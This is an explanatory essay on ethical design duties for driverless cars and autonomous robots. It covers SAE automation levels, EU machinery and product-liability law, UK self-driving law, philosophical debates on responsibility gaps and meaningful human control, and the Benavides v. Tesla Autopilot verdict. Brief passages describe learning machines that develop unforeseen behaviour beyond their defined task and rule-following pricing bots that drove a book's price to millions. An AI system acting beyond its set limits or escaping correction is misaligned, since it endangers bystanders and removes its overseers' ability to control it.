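# Ethical design requirements for robots and vehicles that act without real-time human control

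## How a machine that chooses its actions differs from a fixed automatic one

Robots and vehicles that act without real-time human control sense their surroundings and select what to do next. They include driverless taxis, warehouse trucks that plan their own routes, and robots that fetch and lift in care homes. Ethical design requirements are what their builders owe to the people the machines can injure or wrong, many of whom never agreed to be near one. Laws and technical standards already contain some of these requirements, while engineers, lawyers and philosophers are still arguing over others.

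The method engineers already use to make dangerous machinery acceptable suits a saw, a press or a robot arm behind a fence. It relies on assumptions about where the machine will move, who can come near it, who runs it and what happens when it stops, and none of these assumptions holds for a driverless car. Many of the duties of people who design newer machines come from working out what has to replace each assumption.

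### Who selects the action, and when

An automatic machine repeats a fixed sequence or reacts in ways its designer listed in advance. A washing machine fills, turns and drains in a set order, and a lift door reopens when something interrupts its light beam. The designer could write a complete list of everything such a machine would ever do. An autonomous system, as the term is used here, is a physical machine that selects its own actions based on what it senses, without a person directing each one. Its designers still write the rules for selecting actions, or train the software that selects them, but the machine chooses each action as it operates, in situations the designers may not have foreseen.

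*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction between an automatic system, which does exactly as programmed, and an autonomous one, which can make choices. That wording needs care, because the computer in a driverless taxi also executes its program exactly. An autonomous system differs in that its program contains a procedure for finding an action rather than the action itself.

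The usual reference for these terms is the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 8373, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021). It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing", without human intervention, and a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with "a degree of autonomy", so every robot has some. A note adds that assessors can judge the degree for a particular application by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. A robot's degree of autonomy therefore depends on the task. For example, a care robot might find its own way down a corridor but lift a patient only while a nurse holds down a button.

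A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps that definition and distinguishes automatic mode, in which a robot executes programmed tasks, from autonomous mode, in which it accomplishes an assigned mission without direct human intervention. In semi-autonomous mode, the program and a person's inputs jointly determine the motion, and either can override the other. For example, the person may take over the steering, or the program may block a steering input that would cause a collision.

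Other classifications grade systems by how much control a person keeps. In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), the record of an American forum, Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described the arrangements in use for unmanned vehicles. An operator may control the vehicle directly. Under "management by consent", the system makes a decision and waits for approval. Under "management by exemption", it starts to carry out its decision at once and the operator can only override it, which is little help if the action takes half a second. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) uses the word "autonomous" only for systems that decide and act without human supervision, but describes the boundary as "not black and white".

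### The driving levels

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes the common scale for road vehicles. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, divides the work of driving between a person and a machine. This work includes steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it, but not choosing the destination.

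At Level 0 the person does all the driving, even in a car with automatic emergency braking, because such a device intervenes only for a moment. At Level 1 the machine controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the person still watches the road and corrects the machine. From Level 3 upward the car has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while switched on. A person at Level 3 need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request, a signal for someone in the vehicle to resume driving. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures and limits, so the person is a passenger and may sleep. At Level 5 the system can do all this on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage.

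The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for ethics. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, distinguishes Level 3 trips, on which a person must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety", from Level 4 trips, on which a person must drive only to reach the destination.

An SAE automation level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car may offer a Level 2 feature for highways and a Level 4 feature for parking. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish it conclusively. The levels are not a ranking. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer. The standard also separates a person's role from how well they perform it, so someone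 who has fallen asleep behind the wheel at Level 3 still has the role of being ready to take over. A level therefore describes who is supposed to do what, and is not evidence that the person can do it or that the car is safe.

### The method for a fixed machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets out the older method in full. It replaces a directive built on the same principles. A palletising arm, a robot that stacks boxes on pallets, illustrates the method.

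The manufacturer first determines the limits of the machine, including its intended use, as described in the instructions, and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is any other use that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. The intended use of a robot arm might be to stack boxes up to a certain weight. Its reasonably foreseeable misuse would include a worker leaning in to straighten a crooked box without halting the line. The manufacturer then lists the hazards, or potential sources of injury. The arm can crush someone against the pallet, drop a box, or give an electric shock. For each hazard, the manufacturer estimates a risk, which combines the severity of the possible injury with its probability. The Regulation prescribes no formula for combining them. The manufacturer then judges whether the risk needs reducing and, if so, reduces it.

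Designers must apply the remedies in a fixed order. They must first eliminate the hazard if they can, for example by limiting the arm's reach so that it cannot pin anyone against a wall. Where a risk remains, they must add protective measures, such as a fence. They may rely on warnings, training and protective clothing only for the risks that are still left. Removing a hazard is better than warning about it because a warning works only if every worker heeds it every time. The process is also iterative, since a new guard may create a new hazard.

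Under European Union rules on guards, fixed fence panels must be removable only with tools. A gate that workers use frequently needs an interlock, which stops the robot arm when the gate opens and keeps it from starting until the gate closes. If a worker could reach the arm while it was still slowing down, the gate must also stay locked until the danger has passed. Light curtains and laser scanners, which detect a person without blocking the way, are protective devices. They do not count as emergency stops, according to the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2014), so a machine that has them still needs a red emergency stop button.

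An emergency stop is a control that halts a hazardous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. On ordinary machinery, the stop control overrides the start control, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode. Releasing the button must only permit a restart, not trigger one. The emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them, so a manufacturer cannot omit the fence around a robot arm because the arm has an emergency stop. The European Union does not require an emergency stop where it would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures the risk requires.

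That last exception hardly matters for a fenced arm, because halting the arm nearly always helps. The European Commission's guide to the older directive treats stopping a function, or cutting its power, as standard ways to bring it under control after a fault. If duplicate parts allow a function to continue despite a fault, the machine must detect the fault so that it can still reach or keep a safe state. The arm is plainly in a safe state when it is motionless and without power, and nothing is about to fall.

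### Three machines compared

The same method gives very different results for the arm, for a vehicle that carries goods among warehouse workers, and for a driverless car on a motorway.

| Assumption | Fenced palletising arm | Warehouse vehicle among workers | Driverless car on a motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known path | Holds: the program fixes each position | Partly: known map, but route and detours vary | Fails: traffic shapes every manoeuvre |
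| Enclosed space | Holds: a fence keeps people out | Fails: walls around the site, but people on the floor | Fails: anyone may drive there |
| Trained operator | Holds | Partly: trained staff nearby, rarely attending to this vehicle | Fails: untrained passengers, or nobody |
| Safe stopped state | Holds | Usually, unless the vehicle blocks an exit or holds up a load | Fails in a live traffic lane |

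An engineer who installs a fixed automatic arm can draw the whole volume it will sweep through and list the hazards inside it. Some warehouse vehicles are nearly as predictable. According to the draft ISO vocabulary, an automated guided vehicle follows a predetermined path indicated by markers or outside commands, which makes it close to an automatic machine, unlike a vehicle that plans its own way around a dropped pallet. No list of positions or situations on a motorway could be complete, so the designer instead has to define an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, speeds, weather, places) in which a system is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a feature for low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

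This creates a duty to state the domain honestly and to make the system keep to it. The second part is harder than it sounds because the system must determine when it is leaving its domain, and the designers must get that determination right. In another of SAE International's examples, a feature that needs visible lane lines meets a short stretch where they have faded, and it continues by using its digital map and following the car ahead. Further on, the lines disappear for longer, and it issues a takeover request.

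A domain can also turn out to be wrong once the system is in use. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that regulators should keep revising the permitted pairs of use and context instead of relying on one set of tests fixed in advance, because nobody can say beforehand what success means in every context that a learning system will meet. It cites the procedures of the US Food and Drug Administration as an "existence proof". Those procedures show that a regulator can work this way, but they don't settle how much harm on public roads would be acceptable during the revisions.

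A fence protects people without the robot arm having to detect them. Without a fence, the machine must detect them itself, so for mobile machinery that works autonomously, the European Union asks for an enclosed zone, detection of obstacles and people, or both. With detection, the protected space moves with the vehicle, and its size depends on speed. A vehicle moving at speed *v* and braking at a steady rate *a* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. For a warehouse vehicle at 1.5 metres per second, braking gently at 1 metre per second squared, that is about 1.1 metres, so a scanner with a range of a few metres is enough. For a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), braking at 6 metres per second squared, it is 75 metres. Other drivers can change lanes or brake while the car covers that distance, so the system has to predict what they will do as well as detect them.

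A self-driving car also has to decide how close to pass other road users. At the National Academy of Engineering's forum, Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, gave the example of a car that must drive between a school bus and a cyclist. The bus may be full of children, and the cyclist has no protection. Moving away from either one shifts some risk to the other. The car's designer therefore has to decide how to divide risk among strangers, which the designer of a fenced robot arm never has to do.

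The designer of a fixed automatic arm can expect its operator to have read the instructions, but a self-driving car may carry a passenger who cannot drive, or no one at all. This affects the design of overrides, which are any means by which a person stops, corrects or replaces the machine's choice, such as pressing an emergency stop or seizing the steering wheel. A stop command always takes priority on the arm, but a moving car may sometimes delay its response. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to hand over control as soon as the person asks, since that person may have noticed a failure that the system has not. A Level 4 system may make the person wait, for example until it has finished a tight curve or left a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver. In a car without driving controls, a passenger may have only a stop lever, which might bring the car to the shoulder or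 halt it where it is. The designer therefore has to decide who may override the machine and when the machine may delay.

In remote assistance, a distant person sends a vehicle advice or permission but does not steer it. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises the object as an empty bag and tells the car to drive on.

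The assumption that stopping makes a machine safe fails most completely. Suppose a driverless car halts in a motorway lane. A driver approaching from behind at 30 metres per second, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, travels 45 metres before braking and another 75 before stopping. On a bend or in fog, the driver may not see the car from 120 metres away. Unlike a stopped arm, the stopped car is a hazard. A driverless car therefore needs a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that the system brings the car to when a trip cannot or should not continue, to reduce the risk of a crash. SAE International's example for a freeway feature is to leave the active lanes before stopping. Designers must provide enough working equipment after a failure (a backup power source, a spare computer) to complete one more manoeuvre, and a sound way of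 choosing where it ends, neither of which the arm needed. If the driving system itself has failed, the car may have to stop in its lane. Even a successful manoeuvre can injure someone, as one did in San Francisco in 2023.

European law partly reflects this difference. The general stopping rules in the EU's Machinery Regulation do not apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery, which has separate braking requirements. Vehicle approval law covers cars.

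### Whether "autonomous" is the wrong word

Some engineers would rather not use the word "autonomous", and SAE International lists it among the terms it advises against. In law, autonomy means self-government, but even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. The word also obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help; under SAE's standard, such a vehicle would be called cooperative. At the National Academy of Engineering's forum, Ito described an autonomous system as simply a highly automated one, and traced the idea back to 1849, when Austria attacked Venice with unmanned balloons carrying explosives. He said "there is no such thing as pure autonomy" because every system is part of a larger one.

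The objection is right that people chose the machine's objective, limits, training data and domain. But an objective and a set of limits usually leave many actions open, and the machine has to select one. If only the source of its goals mattered, designers would have the same duties to the public for a driverless taxi as for a circular saw. Ito's balloon goes where the wind takes it, so it is a poor precedent for a car that decides whether to change lanes. Lin gave the same forum a better example. Two pricing programs on Amazon, both following rules that people had written, bid against each other until a textbook cost millions of dollars, a price nobody had selected.

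Accepting the objection would not reduce the designers' responsibility either. Lin told the National Academy of Engineering's forum that programmed decisions are premeditated, and that both law and ethics treat premeditated acts differently from spontaneous ones. Unlike a driver who swerves in panic, a company that programs when its cars swerve has had months to consider a rule that applies to its whole fleet.

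The term "autonomous" is usable if it means only that a machine selects actions based on what it senses, and does not imply self-government or independence from people. A car that waits for permission to drive over an empty bag is still autonomous in this sense, although a person selected that one action.

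## Arguments about who answers for a machine's choice, and how liability law assigns it

A remote assistant who tells a car to drive over an empty bag answers for that decision, but it is less clear who answers when the car's own software chooses an action that hurts someone. Some philosophers think it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible in certain cases, which they call responsibility gaps. If they are right, a company that deploys such a machine in public exposes strangers to injuries for which nobody will answer.

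### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its usual name. He starts with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The maker passes control to the operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

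A second version of the argument comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), who wrote about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. Put together, the two run as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts, deciding freely and having suitable alternatives.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular actions, because these depend on what it has encountered since it left the factory.
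3. The operator did not select the action either, and often could not have supervised it.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility, because punishing it would be meaningless.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So, if nobody was careless, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for the harm.

Matthias illustrates the loss of control with a vehicle on Mars. In his first version, a technician on Earth steers the vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. In his second version, the vehicle stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. If this vehicle drives into a hole, it does so without a command from the operator. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly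 written, and that the decision relied on pictures the vehicle took after it landed. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that learns by experiment that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child.

Sparrow argues that no one can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. A programmer who warned the army that this might happen has passed the risk to the army. The officer who deploys the weapon does not pick its targets, and the weapon cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to answer for each killing, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so he wants moral practice and the law to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

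### Whether the premises hold

A manufacturer that cannot predict a machine's individual actions may still be able to control the risk they pose. Matthias discusses statistical prediction only in a footnote, where he argues that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that does not rule out a particular error and so does not help settle who is responsible. That may be true of one late lift, but a company deciding whether to release a thousand taxis can estimate how often they will hit someone, and it chooses their speed, their territory and the date they start work. Although the maker of the robot dog could not have foreseen the gallop, it could have expected a toy that experiments with its gait to run into children sometimes, and it could have limited the toy's speed. Matthias concedes part of this in another footnote, where he allows that a lift maker might be responsible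 for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings.

His claim about learning also applies to fewer machines than he expected. He thought useful machines would have to abandon the separation between programming, training and operation. A company that trains its driving software in advance, tests it and installs the same version across its fleet has kept that separation. Its engineers may be unable to predict a neural network's behavior by inspecting it, but they can test the version before anyone rides in a car that uses it, and withdraw it if it performs badly. The argument applies most strongly to machines that keep changing after sale without anyone checking the changes, and designers can choose not to build those.

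Sparrow rules out each candidate so easily because he asks whether that candidate alone controlled the choice. Sven Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that an automated car acts as part of a collaboration. People set its goals, supervise it and can change how it behaves, so they share responsibility according to their roles. Responsibility in traffic is already shared this way. As Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the maker answers for a car's technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the road. Nyholm's argument applies well to a company that watches its fleet and revises the software, but not to a passenger in a driverless taxi, who supervises nothing.

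When several people share responsibility, each may also deserve less blame than the harm seems to call for. Ten engineers, for example, could each make a small and understandable mistake, and together those mistakes could cause a death. In *Technologically Blurred Accountability?*, Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017) define a responsibility gap roughly as a case where some degree of blame seems fitting but nobody deserves that much. They argue that everyday ideas about responsibility are nevertheless adequate for the new machines.

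One way to make up the shortfall is to hold the organisation responsible. A company has test results and crash reports that no single engineer has read in full, so it can be at fault for failing to connect them. Like Sparrow's weapon, a company cannot suffer, but it can pay compensation, explain what it did, lose its licence and change its software, which is most of what people want from whoever is responsible.

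A company can also accept responsibility in advance for what its machines do, much as an employer does for the mistakes of its staff. This weakens the objection that holding the company responsible is unjust, since it accepted the terms in exchange for the profits. Such acceptance counts only if whoever gives it understands the risk and could have refused it, which is hardly true of a passenger who taps "agree" to hail a driverless taxi.

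Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, adds that "responsibility" covers several practices: treating an act as showing someone's character, asking for the reasons behind it, and imposing a sanction. A company may owe the family of a dead pedestrian a full explanation even if nobody in it deserves punishment.

Matthias deliberately treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but courts often apply strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault. So victims can be compensated even when no one is to blame. Müller observes that nobody assumes that someone is responsible for every event, and suggests that the real issue may be how to distribute risk.

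These replies leave a much smaller gap, since there may still be deaths for which someone pays compensation and someone explains what happened, but nobody deserves blame. That is hard on the bereaved, but it already happens when a part fails in a way that no reasonable inspection would have caught. Sparrow's argument remains stronger for weapons, which select people to kill, than for self-driving taxis.

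### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) accept that responsibility requires control, and like Matthias they draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. But they think people can control a system without operating it directly or predicting each move. In their view, a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

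Suppose an empty robotaxi, on its way to collect a passenger, catches up with a slow cyclist on a road where double lines forbid overtaking. To satisfy tracking, the car must change its behaviour when the reasons change. It should leave more room if the cyclist wobbles and abandon an overtake if a child steps out. The company's promise of a faster pickup should not make it pass more closely. Staying behind for ten minutes on an otherwise empty road obeys the traffic rule but ignores the waiting passenger and perhaps the cyclist, who may dislike having a car close behind.

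Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned almost exactly this case into a calculation. They took it from a real drive in which Tesla's software stayed behind a cyclist. Their simulated car has four possible paths: three overtakes with different gaps, and staying behind. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver wants to avoid delay, and a cyclist wants room and does not want a car following for long. Each path gets a score from 0 to 1 for each of these people, and the total is

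*S* = *B* × (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃),

where the weights *w* add up to 1. The factor *B* equals 1 when the weights are equal and falls to 0 if anyone's weight is zero, so that the calculation cannot ignore a person entirely.

With equal weights, the overtake with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This result is uncomfortable for a measure of moral control, and much of it comes from the model's constants. The model multiplies a score by *e*^(−0.2*x*), where *x* is the number of metres by which the car is too close or the number of seconds for which it has followed too long. Passing one metre inside the cyclist's comfort distance lowers the score at that moment by 18%, while following for five seconds too long lowers it by 63%. Changing the weights also changed which manoeuvre scored highest. Tracking is therefore useful for testing whether the car's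 behaviour changes when designers vary a reason, but it does not establish how much each reason should count.

Suppose the robotaxi overtakes at dusk and hits the cyclist. Under tracing, the company must be able to point to someone who understood this risk. The waiting passenger chose only a pickup point. A remote assistant may have seen nothing, because the car never sent a request for help. The engineer who set the passing distance perhaps did not know how badly the sensors judge distance at dusk. The executive who approved the service may have known the overall crash rate but never heard of the passing distance. Each of them understood only a part, so tracing fails, even if the car had tracked everyone's reasons well until that evening. To fix this, the company must give someone all of this information and the authority to refuse approval.

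A car can also meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. If an executive knows that the car passes cyclists too closely and releases it anyway, the executive clearly deserves the blame.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

In practice, people often do find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its owners.

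Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel light showed that a valve had received the command to close, not that it had closed. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor, and much of the blame fell on them. She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, had a few minutes to work out what was happening. Another example is the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after which prosecutors charged the test car's operator and not the company.

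The operators in these cases did make mistakes, but Elish objects to accounts that blame only them and leave out whoever designed the panel, the handover or the job. Three or four well-known cases cannot show how often operators are blamed this way, but they do show how a designer can cause it by giving a person a formal duty to supervise, removing most of what they need to do it, and keeping them in the system as the last person who could have intervened. Adding a nominal supervisor to close a responsibility gap, where nobody answers for the harm, may only create a moral crumple zone, where a scapegoat is too easily found.

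### Roles fixed in advance in British law

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for a self-driving vehicle before any crash occurs. A company that wants approval for such a vehicle must become its "authorised self-driving entity". It then has a continuing responsibility to ensure that the vehicle drives itself safely and legally. It must also be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

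A licensed operator must oversee journeys that a vehicle makes with nobody in charge of it, as a robotaxi does, and deal with problems on the way. A car that drives itself for only part of a trip has a "user in charge", who sits where they can take control. The user commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The car can issue a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request. The user must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to take control. Once that time runs out, the user is responsible for the driving again, whether or not they have taken control.

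The Act resembles the philosophers' idea of accepting responsibility in advance, and it protects the user in charge from being blamed for the system's failures while the car is driving itself. After a transition demand, that protection depends on how well the time needed to take over has been judged.

Compensation is handled separately, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever is liable, so an injured cyclist does not have to investigate the software. The company faces mostly regulatory penalties, including fines and the suspension or loss of its authorisation. However, the company or the operator commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds safety information, and the offence is more serious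 if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. In June 2025 the British government said it aimed to have the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully in force in the second half of 2027.

### Products that learn under European law

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied separately. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still apply to older products.

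In judging this, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. European law thus reverses Matthias's inference, since the maker chose to sell a machine whose behaviour it could not predict. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise later from software updates within their control, or from failing to supply updates needed for safety.

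A victim would still struggle to prove that a neural network was defective, so the directive eases the burden of proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

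Strict liability of this kind does not guarantee payment for every injury. If a robotaxi with no defect hits someone, the victim has to rely on national traffic law. Manufacturers can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence leaves a small part of the responsibility gap in place.

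### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Florida had to divide fault between a driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road, so the car was still partly under human control. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and struck a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

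Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The case involving the driver McGee was the first such case with a third party as the victim, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed and dismissed two others. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but Bloom ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She also thought that drivers might find it hard to find Autopilot's risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

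In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's share is about $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks that share into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). The victims therefore cannot collect the other $86 million through this verdict.

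The plaintiffs said that the car lacked three features: geofencing, which would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road; a camera to check that he was watching the road; and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supporting Tesla in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), adds that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily and may be hit from behind.

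These are good arguments about the braking, but they are weaker on geofencing, which was a decision about where to offer the system. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told the German broadcaster DW that Tesla had designed Autopilot only for controlled-access highways and had deliberately let drivers use it elsewhere. If so, Tesla defined an operational design domain but did not restrict the system to it. Tesla calls it speculation that any of the three features would have changed McGee's behaviour, and people did drop things and look for them long before Autopilot existed. The dispute comes down to whether McGee would have taken his eyes off the road for as long if he had known he was driving without assistance.

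Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Failing that, they asked it to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed their own brief the same day. The Chamber's case tracker, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

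McGee had his foot on the accelerator and could have looked up, so he is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. His case is better evidence of how much blame a jury will assign to a person when one is available. A robotaxi would have no driver to take the 67%, so a court would have to assign that share to the companies involved or to nobody.

### What designers have to provide

Sharing responsibility works only if the shares cover everything the machine does. Before a vehicle or robot goes into service, its makers and operators should record which organisation is responsible for the action-selecting software, updates, maintenance and supervision during use. Within each organisation, a particular person needs the information and authority that tracing responsibility requires. For cars, British law meets the first of these requirements by identifying the responsible organisations. A hospital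 that buys a lifting robot from one company and its navigation software from another has to assign these responsibilities by contract, and should do so before the robot first lifts a patient.

Explaining a machine's choice, or apportioning fault for it, requires knowing what it sensed, which software version it was running, which action it selected and what requests it issued to anyone nearby. An event recorder can store this information. The company also needs to record its own choices, such as who set the passing distance and on what evidence, because the machine's data will not include them. Victims need access to both records. In the Benavides case, Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have certain data from the crash, but an outside researcher retrieved them. Electrek reports that the judge penalised the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

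A person should not be given a duty they cannot perform. If responsibility requires control, a designer cannot make users responsible just by writing "the user must supervise" in a manual. The user needs to notice the problem, understand it, and have a working control and time to use it. If a designer cannot show that ordinary users meet all these conditions, the duty belongs with the machine or the company. The same applies to a remote assistant who watches too many vehicles, and to a nurse who, according to the manual, must catch a lifting robot's mistakes while attending to another patient.

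Philosophical argument can support the third requirement, but it takes experiments to determine how many seconds a distracted person needs to take back control, or whether drivers trust a system less after reading a warning. How liability affects safety is also an empirical question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicts that large verdicts will lead manufacturers to abandon safety features that would have saved lives, while Electrek argues that such verdicts make companies pay for overselling what their systems can do. Both predictions are plausible, and they can be tested by looking at which features manufacturers add, restrict or withdraw after they lose in court.

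## What law and technical standards require of robots and mobile machinery

Liability law mostly takes effect after someone is hurt, while product safety law sets conditions that manufacturers must meet before they may sell a machine. The wording of a product safety law shows that a duty exists, whom it binds and when it starts to apply, but does not prove that machines built to comply will injure fewer people. Nobody could yet have proof that the newest duties reduce injuries, because they start to apply only in 2027 or later.

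The main text for robots and mobile machinery is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. According to its preamble, the older directive did not fully cover newer machines, which depend less on operators, can learn new actions and may soon work in unstructured places such as construction sites. The Regulation excludes household appliances that other directives cover, such as a washing machine with Wi-Fi, but does not make clear whether a humanoid robot sold for housework would count as a household appliance.

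### What a learning machine may do and change

The strictest new rules concern control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Under the safety requirements in Annex III of the European Union's Regulation, these systems must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". For a warehouse truck, the movement space is an area on a map, and an inspector can test the limit by sending the truck towards the edge. The task limit is harder to test because the manufacturer defines the task. A humanoid sold to "assist factory staff" may have a task so broad that hardly any action falls outside it.

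The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A truck may therefore learn a quicker route to the loading dock, but not to save time by braking later near people. This answers part of Matthias's worry about machines that keep changing after sale. The risk assessment must also cover hazards from later learning, but only those foreseeable at the time of sale as part of "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. If the machine develops in a way nobody foresaw, only the ban on dangerous changes still applies, and it works only if the designers have built in a way to detect them.

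The European Union also requires that it be possible to correct the machine "at all times", so that it keeps its "inherent safety". The Regulation does not specify who makes the correction, how fast or by what means. Correction could mean a worker halting a truck that is heading for a colleague or, arguably, an engineer sending out new software the following week. The phrase "at all times" suggests the first reading, but "inherent safety" suggests the second, because engineers use that term for safety that comes from the design itself. A cautious designer would provide for both immediate intervention and later software updates.

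The Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data on the "safety related decision-making process", and the manufacturer must arrange for the machine to keep the data for one year. It also requires control systems in general to keep a separate five-year log of interventions and of the versions of safety software installed after sale. Both records are kept "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them, so the worker would have to ask a court for disclosure in a liability case. If the claim starts more than a year after the accident, the decision data may already have been deleted.

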